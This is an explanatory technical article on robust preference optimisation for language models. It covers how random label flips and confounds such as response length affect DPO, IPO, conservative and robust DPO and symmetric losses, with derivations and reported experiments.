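# Robust preference optimisation: training language models on noisy and confounded human comparisons

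## Preference training and two kinds of bad label

Robust preference optimisation is a group of methods for training language models on human judgements when some of those judgements are wrong. Developers usually collect the judgements as comparisons, in which a person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones and less like the rejected ones. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the bad labels. Some assume that annotators make random mistakes, while others assume that something besides quality, such as the length of a response, influences the choice.

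### Comparisons and the reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up learning from comparisons, using Atari games and simulated robots, before anyone applied the method to chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and marked the better one. A neural network, called a reward model, learned to assign rewards that would explain their choices.

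The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs, close kin to the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives the probability p that an annotator prefers one response to another as

p = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Developers train a reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(margin) over all comparisons.

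*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions about people behind this formula. It assumes that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal error to the value of each response and picks the higher total. The difference between the two errors is assumed to follow the same logistic distribution, centred on zero, for every pair. Such errors cancel over many annotators. A shared taste for long answers does not cancel, because it shifts everyone's error in favour of the longer answer, and a reward model fitted to those labels includes the shift in its rewards.

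There is also little evidence about any single response. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a training set typically appears in one comparison, so a reward model has to predict its score from features it shares with other responses, such as length.

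### From the reward to direct preference optimisation

In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is only the first stage. In the second, the developer trains the language model, here called the policy and written π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt and y a response that the policy writes. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy could drift towards responses unlike any the reward model learned from, where its scores mean little.

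Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, follows from the objective above. For any reward r, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The reason is that, with π* defined this way, the objective for a given prompt rearranges into −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

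Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* leaves the DPO loss for one comparison:

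−log σ( β log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)] ).

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β times a log-ratio of probabilities, called the implicit reward, in place of the reward. The whole expression inside σ is again the margin. A bad label therefore does much the same harm in either loss.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. By August 2026, *PLC-DPO* (2026) was describing DPO as a standard objective for offline alignment (training on a fixed set of comparisons). The paper also objected that DPO treats every label as true.

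The gradient of the loss makes the objection concrete. Writing m for the margin, it is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)].

A training step therefore raises the probability of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected one, and scales the change by the weight σ(−m). The weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.95 at a margin of −3. At a margin of 3 it is only 0.05, because the policy already ranks the responses as the label does and needs little correction. Suppose that the policy correctly separates two responses by 3 but the annotator's label is backwards. The margin relative to the label is then −3, so the comparison has about twenty times the weight it would have had with the right label. Removing the weight is not a good solution, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it can make the language model degenerate into repeated words.

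The same weight determines where training settles. For a pair of responses A and B, let q be the share of labels that favour A, and let m now stand for A's implicit reward minus B's. The labels for A push m up with total weight q · σ(−m), and those for B push it down with total weight (1 − q) · σ(m). The two balance when σ(m) = q, or equivalently when m = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of the observed share. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) points out that whenever noise moves the observed share away from the clean one, it also moves DPO's target margin. A real policy only approaches this target, because it shares its parameters across all prompts and stops after a few passes over the data. The target is still useful for analysing the damage from bad labels, because random errors and confounds move it in different ways.

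### Random label noise

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard definition of random noise. Each label reverses with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, which is below one half and does not depend on what the responses contain. If an error-free annotator would prefer A with probability p, the observed probability is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

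With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.62. Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The difference from an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, here 0.6, but keeps its sign, so most labels still favour the better response.

For many purposes, a reward only needs to rank responses correctly. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward ranks all responses as the true reward does, the policy optimal for that reward earns more true reward on average than the reference policy. It also proves that for a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss of DPO, the best-fitting reward ranks any two responses as the majority of annotators does. Sun and colleagues, who use the term "order consistency", similarly argue that any reward with the right order is enough for choosing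 the best of several sampled responses. However, both of Nishimori and colleagues' theorems assume unlimited data, and the first gives only the weak guarantee that the policy will improve on the reference policy.

Noise still shrinks the target margin, in the example from 0.85 to 0.49. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a policy that reached its target would multiply the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 4,800 on clean labels and by about 130 on noisy ones. The target shrinks most for strong preferences, falling from 4.6 to 1.35 at p = 0.99, so a smaller β cannot restore all the margins at once. Finding the majority with a given confidence also takes roughly three times as many labels at 0.62 as at 0.7, though more data of the same kind does find it.

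*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), which cites estimates of more than 25% noise in one widely used dataset, defines mislabelled and uncertain data separately. Mislabelled data have a flip rate ε, as above. In uncertain data, the annotator prefers A with probability σ(Δr/ω), where Δr is the true difference in reward, and a larger ω moves every probability closer to 0.5. The two have similar effects when the preference is mild. If p, the probability of preferring A without noise, is 0.7, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers it to 0.62 and ω = 2 lowers it to 0.60. The effects differ more when the choice is obvious. At p = 0.99, the same flip rate gives 0.79 and the same ω gives 0.91, because an unsure annotator still recognises a very bad answer, while the flip rate is the same however obvious the choice.

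Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for carelessness in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. They reasoned that people make errors at some constant rate even when the difference between the options is extreme. Half of these random answers match the correct label by chance, so the assumption is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

Errors can also favour one position and still behave like random flips. Suppose that an annotator tends to click on whichever response appears first. Nishimori and colleagues show that such one-sided errors are equivalent, for training, to symmetric flips at the average error rate, because swapping the two responses and the label together leaves the loss unchanged. This holds when the bias depends on position. It fits badly with one of their own examples, an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's,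 whatever their quality. If GPT-4 wrote the better answer in 80% of the pairs, the average error rate is only 20%, but all the errors fall on the pairs where GPT-4 did worse, and every label there is wrong. Shuffling the positions doesn't help, because the annotator favours GPT-4's answer wherever it appears. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes errors are independent of the particular responses, and that real errors often are not.

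### Confounds

According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), label errors usually depend on content; for example, annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If the flip rate varies from pair to pair but stays below one half on each, the formula for random noise still holds for each pair and no majority is reversed. Errors become a problem when they favour a particular property of the responses. Such a property is a confound because it influences the labels but is not part of the preference that the developer wants the model to learn.

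Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, describe confounded data as a mixture. For a single confound the observed probability is

q = (1 − ε)p* + ε · p_b,

where p* is the probability under the intended preference, p_b the probability under the confound alone, and ε now stands for the share of labels that follow the confound. Random noise is the special case in which p_b is one half: Christiano and colleagues' assumption is this mixture with ε = 0.1.

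Let A be the longer of two answers, and suppose that careful readers prefer it only 40% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of the labels go to the longer answer because of its length, so that p_b = 1. Then q = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. The majority now favours the worse answer, and DPO's target margin for the longer answer over the shorter one moves from −0.41 to +0.32. Of the 30% that followed length, four in ten would have gone to the longer answer anyway, so only 18% of all the labels changed. That is fewer than in the earlier example of random flips, which preserved the order of the two answers, but here the order reverses because every changed label went to the longer answer.

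The table gives the observed probability that a label favours the longer answer at several levels of true preference, with the same rates of random flips (20%) and labels that follow length (30%).

| True probability that the longer answer is preferred | After random flips (ε = 0.2) | After the length confound (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
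| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Random flips pull every value towards one half, whereas the confound pushes every value up and reverses the order first where the true preference is weak. A confounded share of one sixth is enough to reverse it at p* = 0.4, and one eleventh is enough at p* = 0.45. Even where the longer answer is truly preferred, the confound overstates that preference, so the policy learns too large a reward for length.

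More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 100 labels on pairs like the one in the example, the shorter answer still has about a one in twenty chance of coming out ahead by luck. With 1,000 labels, that chance is below one in a million, and the model almost certainly learns the wrong order.

Which remedy can work therefore depends on which of the two faults a dataset has. If labels are flipped at random, a larger dataset helps, and anyone who knows ε can recover the true probability as p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). To correct for a confound, the developer has to know which responses it favours and how strongly. The labels alone do not reveal this, because readers who honestly prefer the longer answer 58% of the time would produce the same share of 0.58. Afzali and colleagues therefore assume that the developer has a separate set of examples for each confound, and they regard some prior knowledge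 of this kind as necessary. Applying the remedy for random flips to a confound can make the estimate worse. On the confounded pair, where 18% of the labels are wrong, the formula with ε = 0.18 turns the observed 0.58 into 0.63, which is further from the true 0.4.

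## How much random label noise ordinary training tolerates

Because random flips don't change which response the majority prefers, DPO can work without correction if the flip rate is low enough. It is hard to tell whether a real dataset is within that limit, because nobody observes its flip rate directly and the published figures measure disagreement, only some of which is error.

### How noisy real comparisons are

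The most quoted range for noise in preference labels is 20–40%. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this range for both human and AI annotators, citing seven papers. One is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), and the other six appear in one of its tables. Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy if it differs from a reference judgement, such as an expert's. In the table's only row about people, 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences were noisy on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The other rows cover AI judges and reward models, with rates from 15% to about 41%.

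Errors by either the annotator or the reference can produce such a disagreement. If each is independently wrong on 11% of pairs, they differ on about 20% of pairs. If each is wrong on 28%, they differ on about 40%. Two careful people can also disagree without either making a mistake. If 70% of readers would prefer the same response in a pair, two readers picked at random disagree 42% of the time.

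The estimate of more than 25% that Im and Li cite is for HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) obtained it by checking the human labels against eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a public test of such models. None of the eight matched the human label on 7.11% of the comparisons, and only one to three did on another 18.66%. Together, these two groups made up 39% of the harmlessness comparisons and 21% of the helpfulness comparisons.

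Three members of the lab then relabelled 160 of the comparisons, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Where no reward model agreed with the original label and the majority of the three also opposed it, they attributed 64% of cases to plain mistakes. Where the three disagreed among themselves, they attributed only 2% to plain mistakes and most of the rest to subjective questions, different criteria or different standards. The figure of 25% therefore includes both errors and honest disagreement. The part with good evidence of error is less than 5% of the dataset (64% of 7.11%), though the comparisons on which the reward models split probably contain further mistakes.

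The relabelling does not give an error rate for the whole dataset either. The new annotators preferred the rejected response in about a quarter of the sampled comparisons, but the sample did not match the dataset's mix of agreement levels. Yeh and colleagues drew 40 comparisons from each of four levels, so comparisons with no agreement made up 25% of the sample but 7% of the dataset.

Datasets with AI labels show similar disagreement. The widely used version of UltraFeedback takes its labels from GPT-4's scores. In *PLC-DPO*, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 unaltered, held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

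### Why one label per pair makes noise worse

DPO's target margin for a pair is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favour the chosen response. This target is finite when the pair has many labels that do not all agree, but a typical pair has only one label, so q is 1 and the target is infinite. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, and the gradient weight σ(−m) never reaches zero. If the label is wrong, DPO keeps increasing the margin in favour of the worse response until training ends or the gradients from similar comparisons balance it. A larger β does not prevent this, because rescaling an infinite target leaves it infinite.

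Azar and colleagues raised this objection to DPO in 2023. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), by several of the same researchers, they also argued that dropping the separate reward model removes an important source of regularisation. Without that regularisation, DPO may converge on a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt.

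Liang and colleagues found that longer training can hurt when labels are noisy. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones that people had chosen. On the original labels, DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 49.0% after one pass over the data to 53.6% after two. With 20% of the labels reversed at random, its win rate fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three, and Mistral-7B's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. The test used 500 posts, so Llama's three-point drop could be chance, but Mistral's eight-point drop is less likely to be.

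Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. For one comparison with margin m it is

(m − ½)².

Every comparison now has the same finite target margin, and the gradient pushes the margin back down if it exceeds that target. With β at 0.1, reaching the target multiplies the policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 150. A wrong label still trains the policy to prefer the wrong response, but only up to the target.

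If a pair has several labels and a share q of them favours response A, the average IPO loss is q(m − ½)² + (1 − q)(m + ½)², where m is A's implicit reward minus B's. The loss is smallest when m = q − ½. Random flips at rate ε change this target to (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), where p is the share favouring A before the flips, so every target shrinks by the same factor. A developer who knew ε could restore the intended log-ratios by multiplying β by 1 − 2ε, but no single change of β does this for DPO.

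The uniform target has two drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that it strengthens the training signal on nearly tied pairs and weakens it on pairs with a clear winner. The target also limits how much a correct label can change the policy, just as it limits the effect of a wrong one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than about 150 to 1 at β = 0.1, a policy that fits the label perfectly under IPO still gives that response the higher probability.

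The evidence that IPO helps in practice is mixed. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. On TL;DR with 40% of labels reversed, Liang and colleagues found that IPO did much better than DPO with Llama-2-7B (51.6% against 35.2%) but worse with Mistral-7B (45.2% against 49.6%).

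### A guarantee for uncorrected training

Im and Li prove that uncorrected training can tolerate a good deal of noise if it stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The result covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose gradient is zero once the margin reaches 1. It bounds the risk, the share of new comparisons on which the trained model's margin has the wrong sign.

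The setting is much simpler than a conversation, with only two possible responses, each a single token and each correct for half of the prompts. The model represents each prompt as a vector in d dimensions. Im and Li assume that the vectors for the two groups of prompts cluster around different directions, with a parameter γ for how tightly they cluster. As a check, they measured these vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors had nearly equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their group's mean, where 1 means the same direction.

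Suppose that there are N comparisons, that the two directions are far enough apart, and that the flip rate satisfies

ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N).

Then, with high probability, the risk is at most c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where C and c are constants. The flip rate appears in the condition but not in the risk bound, so below the threshold the guarantee is as strong as it is for clean labels.

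This is because early training separates the two kinds of prompt using the difference between the average vectors of the two labelled groups. Random flips at rate ε shrink this difference by the factor 1 − 2ε but keep its direction, which changes only through chance variation in a finite sample. Learning becomes unreliable when the shrunken difference is no longer large compared with that variation. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so training needs nine times as many at a flip rate of 40% as at 20%, and 36 times as many at 45%.

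A lemma in the proof has C = 3/2, but it concerns only whether training finds the right direction. For tightly clustered data with γ = 2, it allows a flip rate of up to 25% with 1,000 comparisons and 41% with 10,000. With γ = ¼, it allows only 9% with 10,000 comparisons. These are sufficient conditions, and training may well succeed outside them.

Nearly the same result holds for uncertain data, in which annotators waver most on close calls, after converting ω into an equivalent flip rate. Im and Li also expect the theorem to apply when the flip rate varies between comparisons, with the average rate in place of ε. That seems safe only if the rate is unrelated to the content of the prompts, because flips concentrated in one part of a cluster would change the direction of the average vector as well as its length.

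In the simulations, when the data were well clustered, accuracy fell slowly at first and then almost linearly as the flip rate approached one half. Im and Li found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, each of which tests for one attitude. They avoided HH-RLHF because it is already too noisy to serve as a clean baseline. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for an attitude whose two average vectors were 18.3 apart than for a desire to remove safety precautions, whose vectors were 5.1 apart.

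Noise tolerance depends on the model as well as the dataset. On the safety statements, the distance was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model with the larger distance was also more robust. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and choosing a noise-aware method if it is small. However, their experiments allowed at most six tokens per response, so they tested whether a model picks the right verdict, not whether it writes good answers.

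### What each added 10% of flips costs

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on written text in 2024, with models that were already small for the time. They used DPO to train T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, on summarisation and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model defined which response in each sampled pair was better, so the labels had no errors until the researchers corrupted a chosen share of them. The same reward model then compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO.

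Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, and made the model slightly worse only when the labels were completely random. Liang and colleagues repeat the largest figure, a loss of 30 points for 10 points of noise, without mentioning that it applies only to data that are already very noisy. Gao and colleagues also tried stronger regularisation. A larger β did not reduce the damage, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) significantly harmed performance.

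The table gives later measurements for plain DPO. The first four rows come from Liang and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge. The last row comes from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which used a reward model as the judge and averaged results over three training runs.

| Training data and model | Compared with | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
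| TL;DR, Mistral-7B | Summaries that people chose | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
| TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | Summaries that people chose | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |
| Alpaca Comparison, Mistral-7B | An older OpenAI model | 69.8 | – | 68.3 | – | 65.8 |
| Alpaca Comparison, Llama-2-7B | An older OpenAI model | 51.1 | – | 46.1 | – | 44.7 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO on the unflipped labels | 50 (by definition) | 45.9 | – | 34.5 | – |

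Win rates are not comparable between datasets because the opponents differ. Each additional 10 points of flips lowers the win rate by an average of about 1 point to a little over 5, depending on the experiment, which fits Gao and colleagues' result for moderate noise. None of these experiments goes beyond 40% flips, the level at which steep losses began in the 2024 experiments. Losses show no general sign of accelerating before that point, and both Llama-2-7B rows show a larger loss over the first 20 points of flips than over the next 20. *CompassDPO* (2026) also found plain DPO highly sensitive to flips of up to 30% on a dataset of safety comparisons.

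### Injected and natural noise

Researchers flip preference labels deliberately so that they know exactly which ones they changed. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability, change nothing else, and use the same swaps for every method they compare. Any difference in the results then comes from the flips or the method, apart from chance in training.

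Injected flips add to the errors already in the dataset. If the natural flip rate is ε₀ and the injected rate is ε₁, and the two are independent, the combined rate is ε₀ + ε₁ − 2ε₀ε₁. The last term is needed because some injected flips correct labels that were wrong. With natural noise of 20%, an experiment labelled "20% noise" has a true rate of 32%, and one labelled "40%" has a true rate of 44%. The natural errors also affect the baseline without injected flips, so the measured loss is only the additional loss from the injected flips.

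Liang and colleagues' robust method beats DPO by 16 points on TL;DR with Mistral-7B, even when no label flips are injected. From this they infer that the data contains a significant amount of natural noise. The inference is weak because the method also generates new responses and adds some of them to the training data, which could improve the model even if every original label were correct.

Natural errors are also spread less evenly than injected ones. The disagreements in HH-RLHF were nearly twice as common for harmlessness as for helpfulness, and often concerned pairs in which both answers were bad. Gao and colleagues tested one type of noise that put more errors on close pairs, and it did about as much harm as uniform flips at the same overall rate. But none of their noise types favoured a particular property of the responses, such as length.

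*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes label flips depend on the features of each pair. It uses a randomly initialised logistic model to give every pair a flip probability, then reverses the labels of pairs above a threshold. The errors therefore cluster on similar pairs, but the pattern is arbitrary and not taken from real annotators.

Cleaning a real dataset gives a more direct estimate of how much natural noise harms a model. Yeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF. In 77% of cases, GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. But they cleaned the dataset using the votes of reward models, so some of the gain may come from replacing the annotators' tastes with ones closer to GPT-4's rather than from removing mistakes.

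## Correcting the loss for a known rate of flipped labels

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the loss without changing the data. Random flips cause two problems that this correction might fix. When each pair has only one label and that label is wrong, DPO keeps widening the margin in favour of the worse response. Across many labels, flips shrink the margins that training aims for. The two standard corrections, conservative DPO and robust DPO, each fix one of these problems and make the other worse.

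Below, m is the margin of a comparison under its recorded label, and L(m) = −log σ(m) is the DPO loss. Reversing the label turns m into −m. The two losses differ by the margin because σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, so L(−m) = L(m) + m. All the formulas also apply to a reward model, with m as the difference between its two scores.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, described conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It borrows label smoothing from the training of classifiers, and counts every label as correct with weight 1 − ε and as reversed with weight ε:

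(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m).

The derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε. The loss is therefore lowest at

m = log((1 − ε)/ε),

or 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that point the gradient pushes the margin back down, so a single wrong label can no longer drive it towards infinity. IPO also gives each comparison a finite target, but cDPO's target depends on how far the developer trusts the labels. It is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and only 0.41 for ε = 0.4.

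cDPO adds to the effect of the flips instead of undoing it. In the earlier example, flips at ε = 0.2 lower the share of labels that favour response A from 70% to 62%, so DPO's target is 0.62. cDPO mixes each label with its opposite a second time, which lowers the target to 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.572. The target margin is 0.85 on clean labels, 0.49 for DPO on noisy labels, and 0.29 for cDPO on the same noisy labels.

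### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed robust DPO (rDPO) to recover the clean target, adapting a 2013 method for training classifiers on noisy labels. They looked for a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label.

Such a loss can be found by trying a combination aL(m) + bL(−m). Let m for the moment be the margin under the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the loss is aL(m) + bL(−m). With probability ε it is reversed, and the loss is aL(−m) + bL(m). The average is

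[(1 − ε)a + εb] L(m) + [(1 − ε)b + εa] L(−m).

This equals L(m) at every margin only if (1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and (1 − ε)b + εa = 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The rDPO loss is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed policy, its expected value over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. If a share q of a pair's labels favours A, the average rDPO loss is lowest at σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is the formula for recovering the true probability from noisy labels. In the example, this formula turns 0.62 back into 0.7.

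Substituting L(−m) = L(m) + m makes the two corrections easy to compare:

- cDPO: L(m) + εm
- rDPO: L(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]m

cDPO adds a penalty on the margin, and rDPO adds a reward for it. The gradient weight on each comparison, σ(−m) in DPO, becomes σ(−m) − ε in cDPO and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) in rDPO.

The constant makes rDPO push harder on every label, including the wrong ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues argue that fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the extra push is in the right direction on average. The constant also evens out the influence of different comparisons. Under DPO, a comparison with a margin of −3, which is often mislabelled, has about 20 times the weight of a comparison with a margin of 3. Under rDPO, the ratio is 3.4 at ε = 0.2 and 1.4 at ε = 0.4.

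rDPO's loss can be unbounded below on a finite dataset. Its gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so for a pair with one label the loss keeps falling towards minus infinity as the margin grows. DPO's loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but it approaches zero and its gradient fades. Collecting several labels per pair helps only if they disagree enough, because the rDPO loss for a pair has a minimum only when q, the share of labels favouring one response, lies between ε and 1 − ε. With ten labels and ε = 0.2, a nine-to-one split falls outside this range. The formula for the corrected preference probability then gives (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 1.17, which is above 1.

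Training can still settle if the policy has to treat similar comparisons alike, because correct and flipped labels then push the policy in opposite directions. A large model that can memorise its training set lacks this protection. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues exclude the problem from their theory by assuming that the model's scores are bounded, which caps the margin. In their experiments they trained only briefly, in one case for 1,000 steps of 16 comparisons, or 1.6 passes over the data.

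Removing the bias also makes the loss more variable. By Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula, the standard deviation that flips add to the loss of one comparison is two thirds of the margin at ε = 0.2 and 2.4 times the margin at ε = 0.4. More data averages this variation out, and their main theorem describes how quickly.

### The guarantee for robust DPO

The theorem on the trained policy's reward makes these assumptions:

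- The policy is log-linear. Up to a normalising constant, log π(y|x) is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response, and training changes only the weights. A language model fits this description if training changes only its last layer.
- The features, the weights and the true reward are bounded.
- The responses in the dataset come from the reference policy and vary in every direction of the feature space, a condition known as feature coverage.
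- Clean preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each label flips with the same known probability ε < ½.

If the n comparisons in the sample also cover the feature space, then with high probability the trained policy's average true reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most an amount of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

When the flip rate ε is 0, rDPO is plain DPO on clean labels. To reach the same bound with flipped labels, it needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

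The bound is better for comparing flip rates than for planning a dataset, because it contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest margin the assumptions allow. If margins can reach 5, the constant is about 150. For neural networks whose features change during training, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound only the error in the weights, and that bound includes a term that doesn't approach zero as the dataset grows.

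The theorem also does not establish that the correction helps, because it compares rDPO on noisy labels with DPO on clean labels, not with DPO on the same noisy labels. Im and Li found the same dependence on the flip rate for training without correction, though their guarantee covers only the sign of the margin. Random flips therefore require extra data under either approach, but rDPO also recovers the correct size of the margin.

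### The first experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 Large continued IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored each continuation by how positive it was. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them with 40% of the labels flipped, and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate.

| Training on IMDb with 40% flips | Mean reward |
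|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels, for reference | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| PPO on clean labels, for reference | 0.99 |
| PPO with rDPO's correction in the reward model | 0.94 |
| PPO with label smoothing in the reward model | 0.87 |
| PPO | 0.78 |

PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a separate reward model. The rewards for individual reviews under plain DPO had a standard deviation of 0.32, which suggests that most reviews scored near 1 and about one in eight scored near 0. After 200 steps, rDPO had reached 0.99 and DPO 0.93. DPO then fell to 0.72 by step 400 before partly recovering.

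The task suits rDPO unusually well. Before the flips, the classifier's ranking decided every label, so there were no close calls or honest disagreements. At ε = 0.4, rDPO's gradient weights all lie between 2 and 3, which makes training close to a simple vote among the labels. The correct side wins that vote by about 60 to 40, which is enough when a review only has to be positive.

The second test used Anthropic's HH dataset without added noise. The true flip rate was unknown, so the researchers tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave rDPO its best accuracy on part of the test set. They then measured how much each method raised the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved it by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. With GPT-2 Large and a Llama-2 judge, the order was the same but the gaps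 were smaller, with improvements of 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The researchers reported no margins of error for these figures. They also chose the assumed flip rate to suit rDPO and reused it for cDPO, which somewhat favours their own method.

### Losses that do not need the flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues avoid having to know ε by changing the shape of the loss. They use symmetric losses, which satisfy

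ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

for some constant K at every margin. Under random flips, the expected loss for a comparison whose correct margin is m is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

If L(m) + L(−m) is constant, where m is the margin, then randomly flipping labels at a fixed rate below one half multiplies the expected clean loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the same policy minimises the loss with or without the flips. The logistic loss of DPO does not meet this condition, because L(m) + L(−m) grows with the size of the margin.

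One symmetric loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − m, which is linear in the margin m. As ε approaches one half, the margin term in rDPO's loss dominates, so the loss also becomes linear, apart from its scale. Another symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m). Its gradient weight, σ(m)σ(−m), is greatest at a margin of zero and shrinks on both sides, so a comparison that strongly contradicts the policy has almost no influence. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but it also slows learning when the label is correct and the policy is badly wrong.

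Nishimori and colleagues' guarantee of improvement on the reference policy still holds with noisy labels when the loss is symmetric. The guarantee requires unlimited data and flips that are independent of the responses. It also requires that the clean majority favour the response with the higher true reward, that every pair of responses have some chance of appearing in the data, and that the reference policy give every response a nonzero probability.

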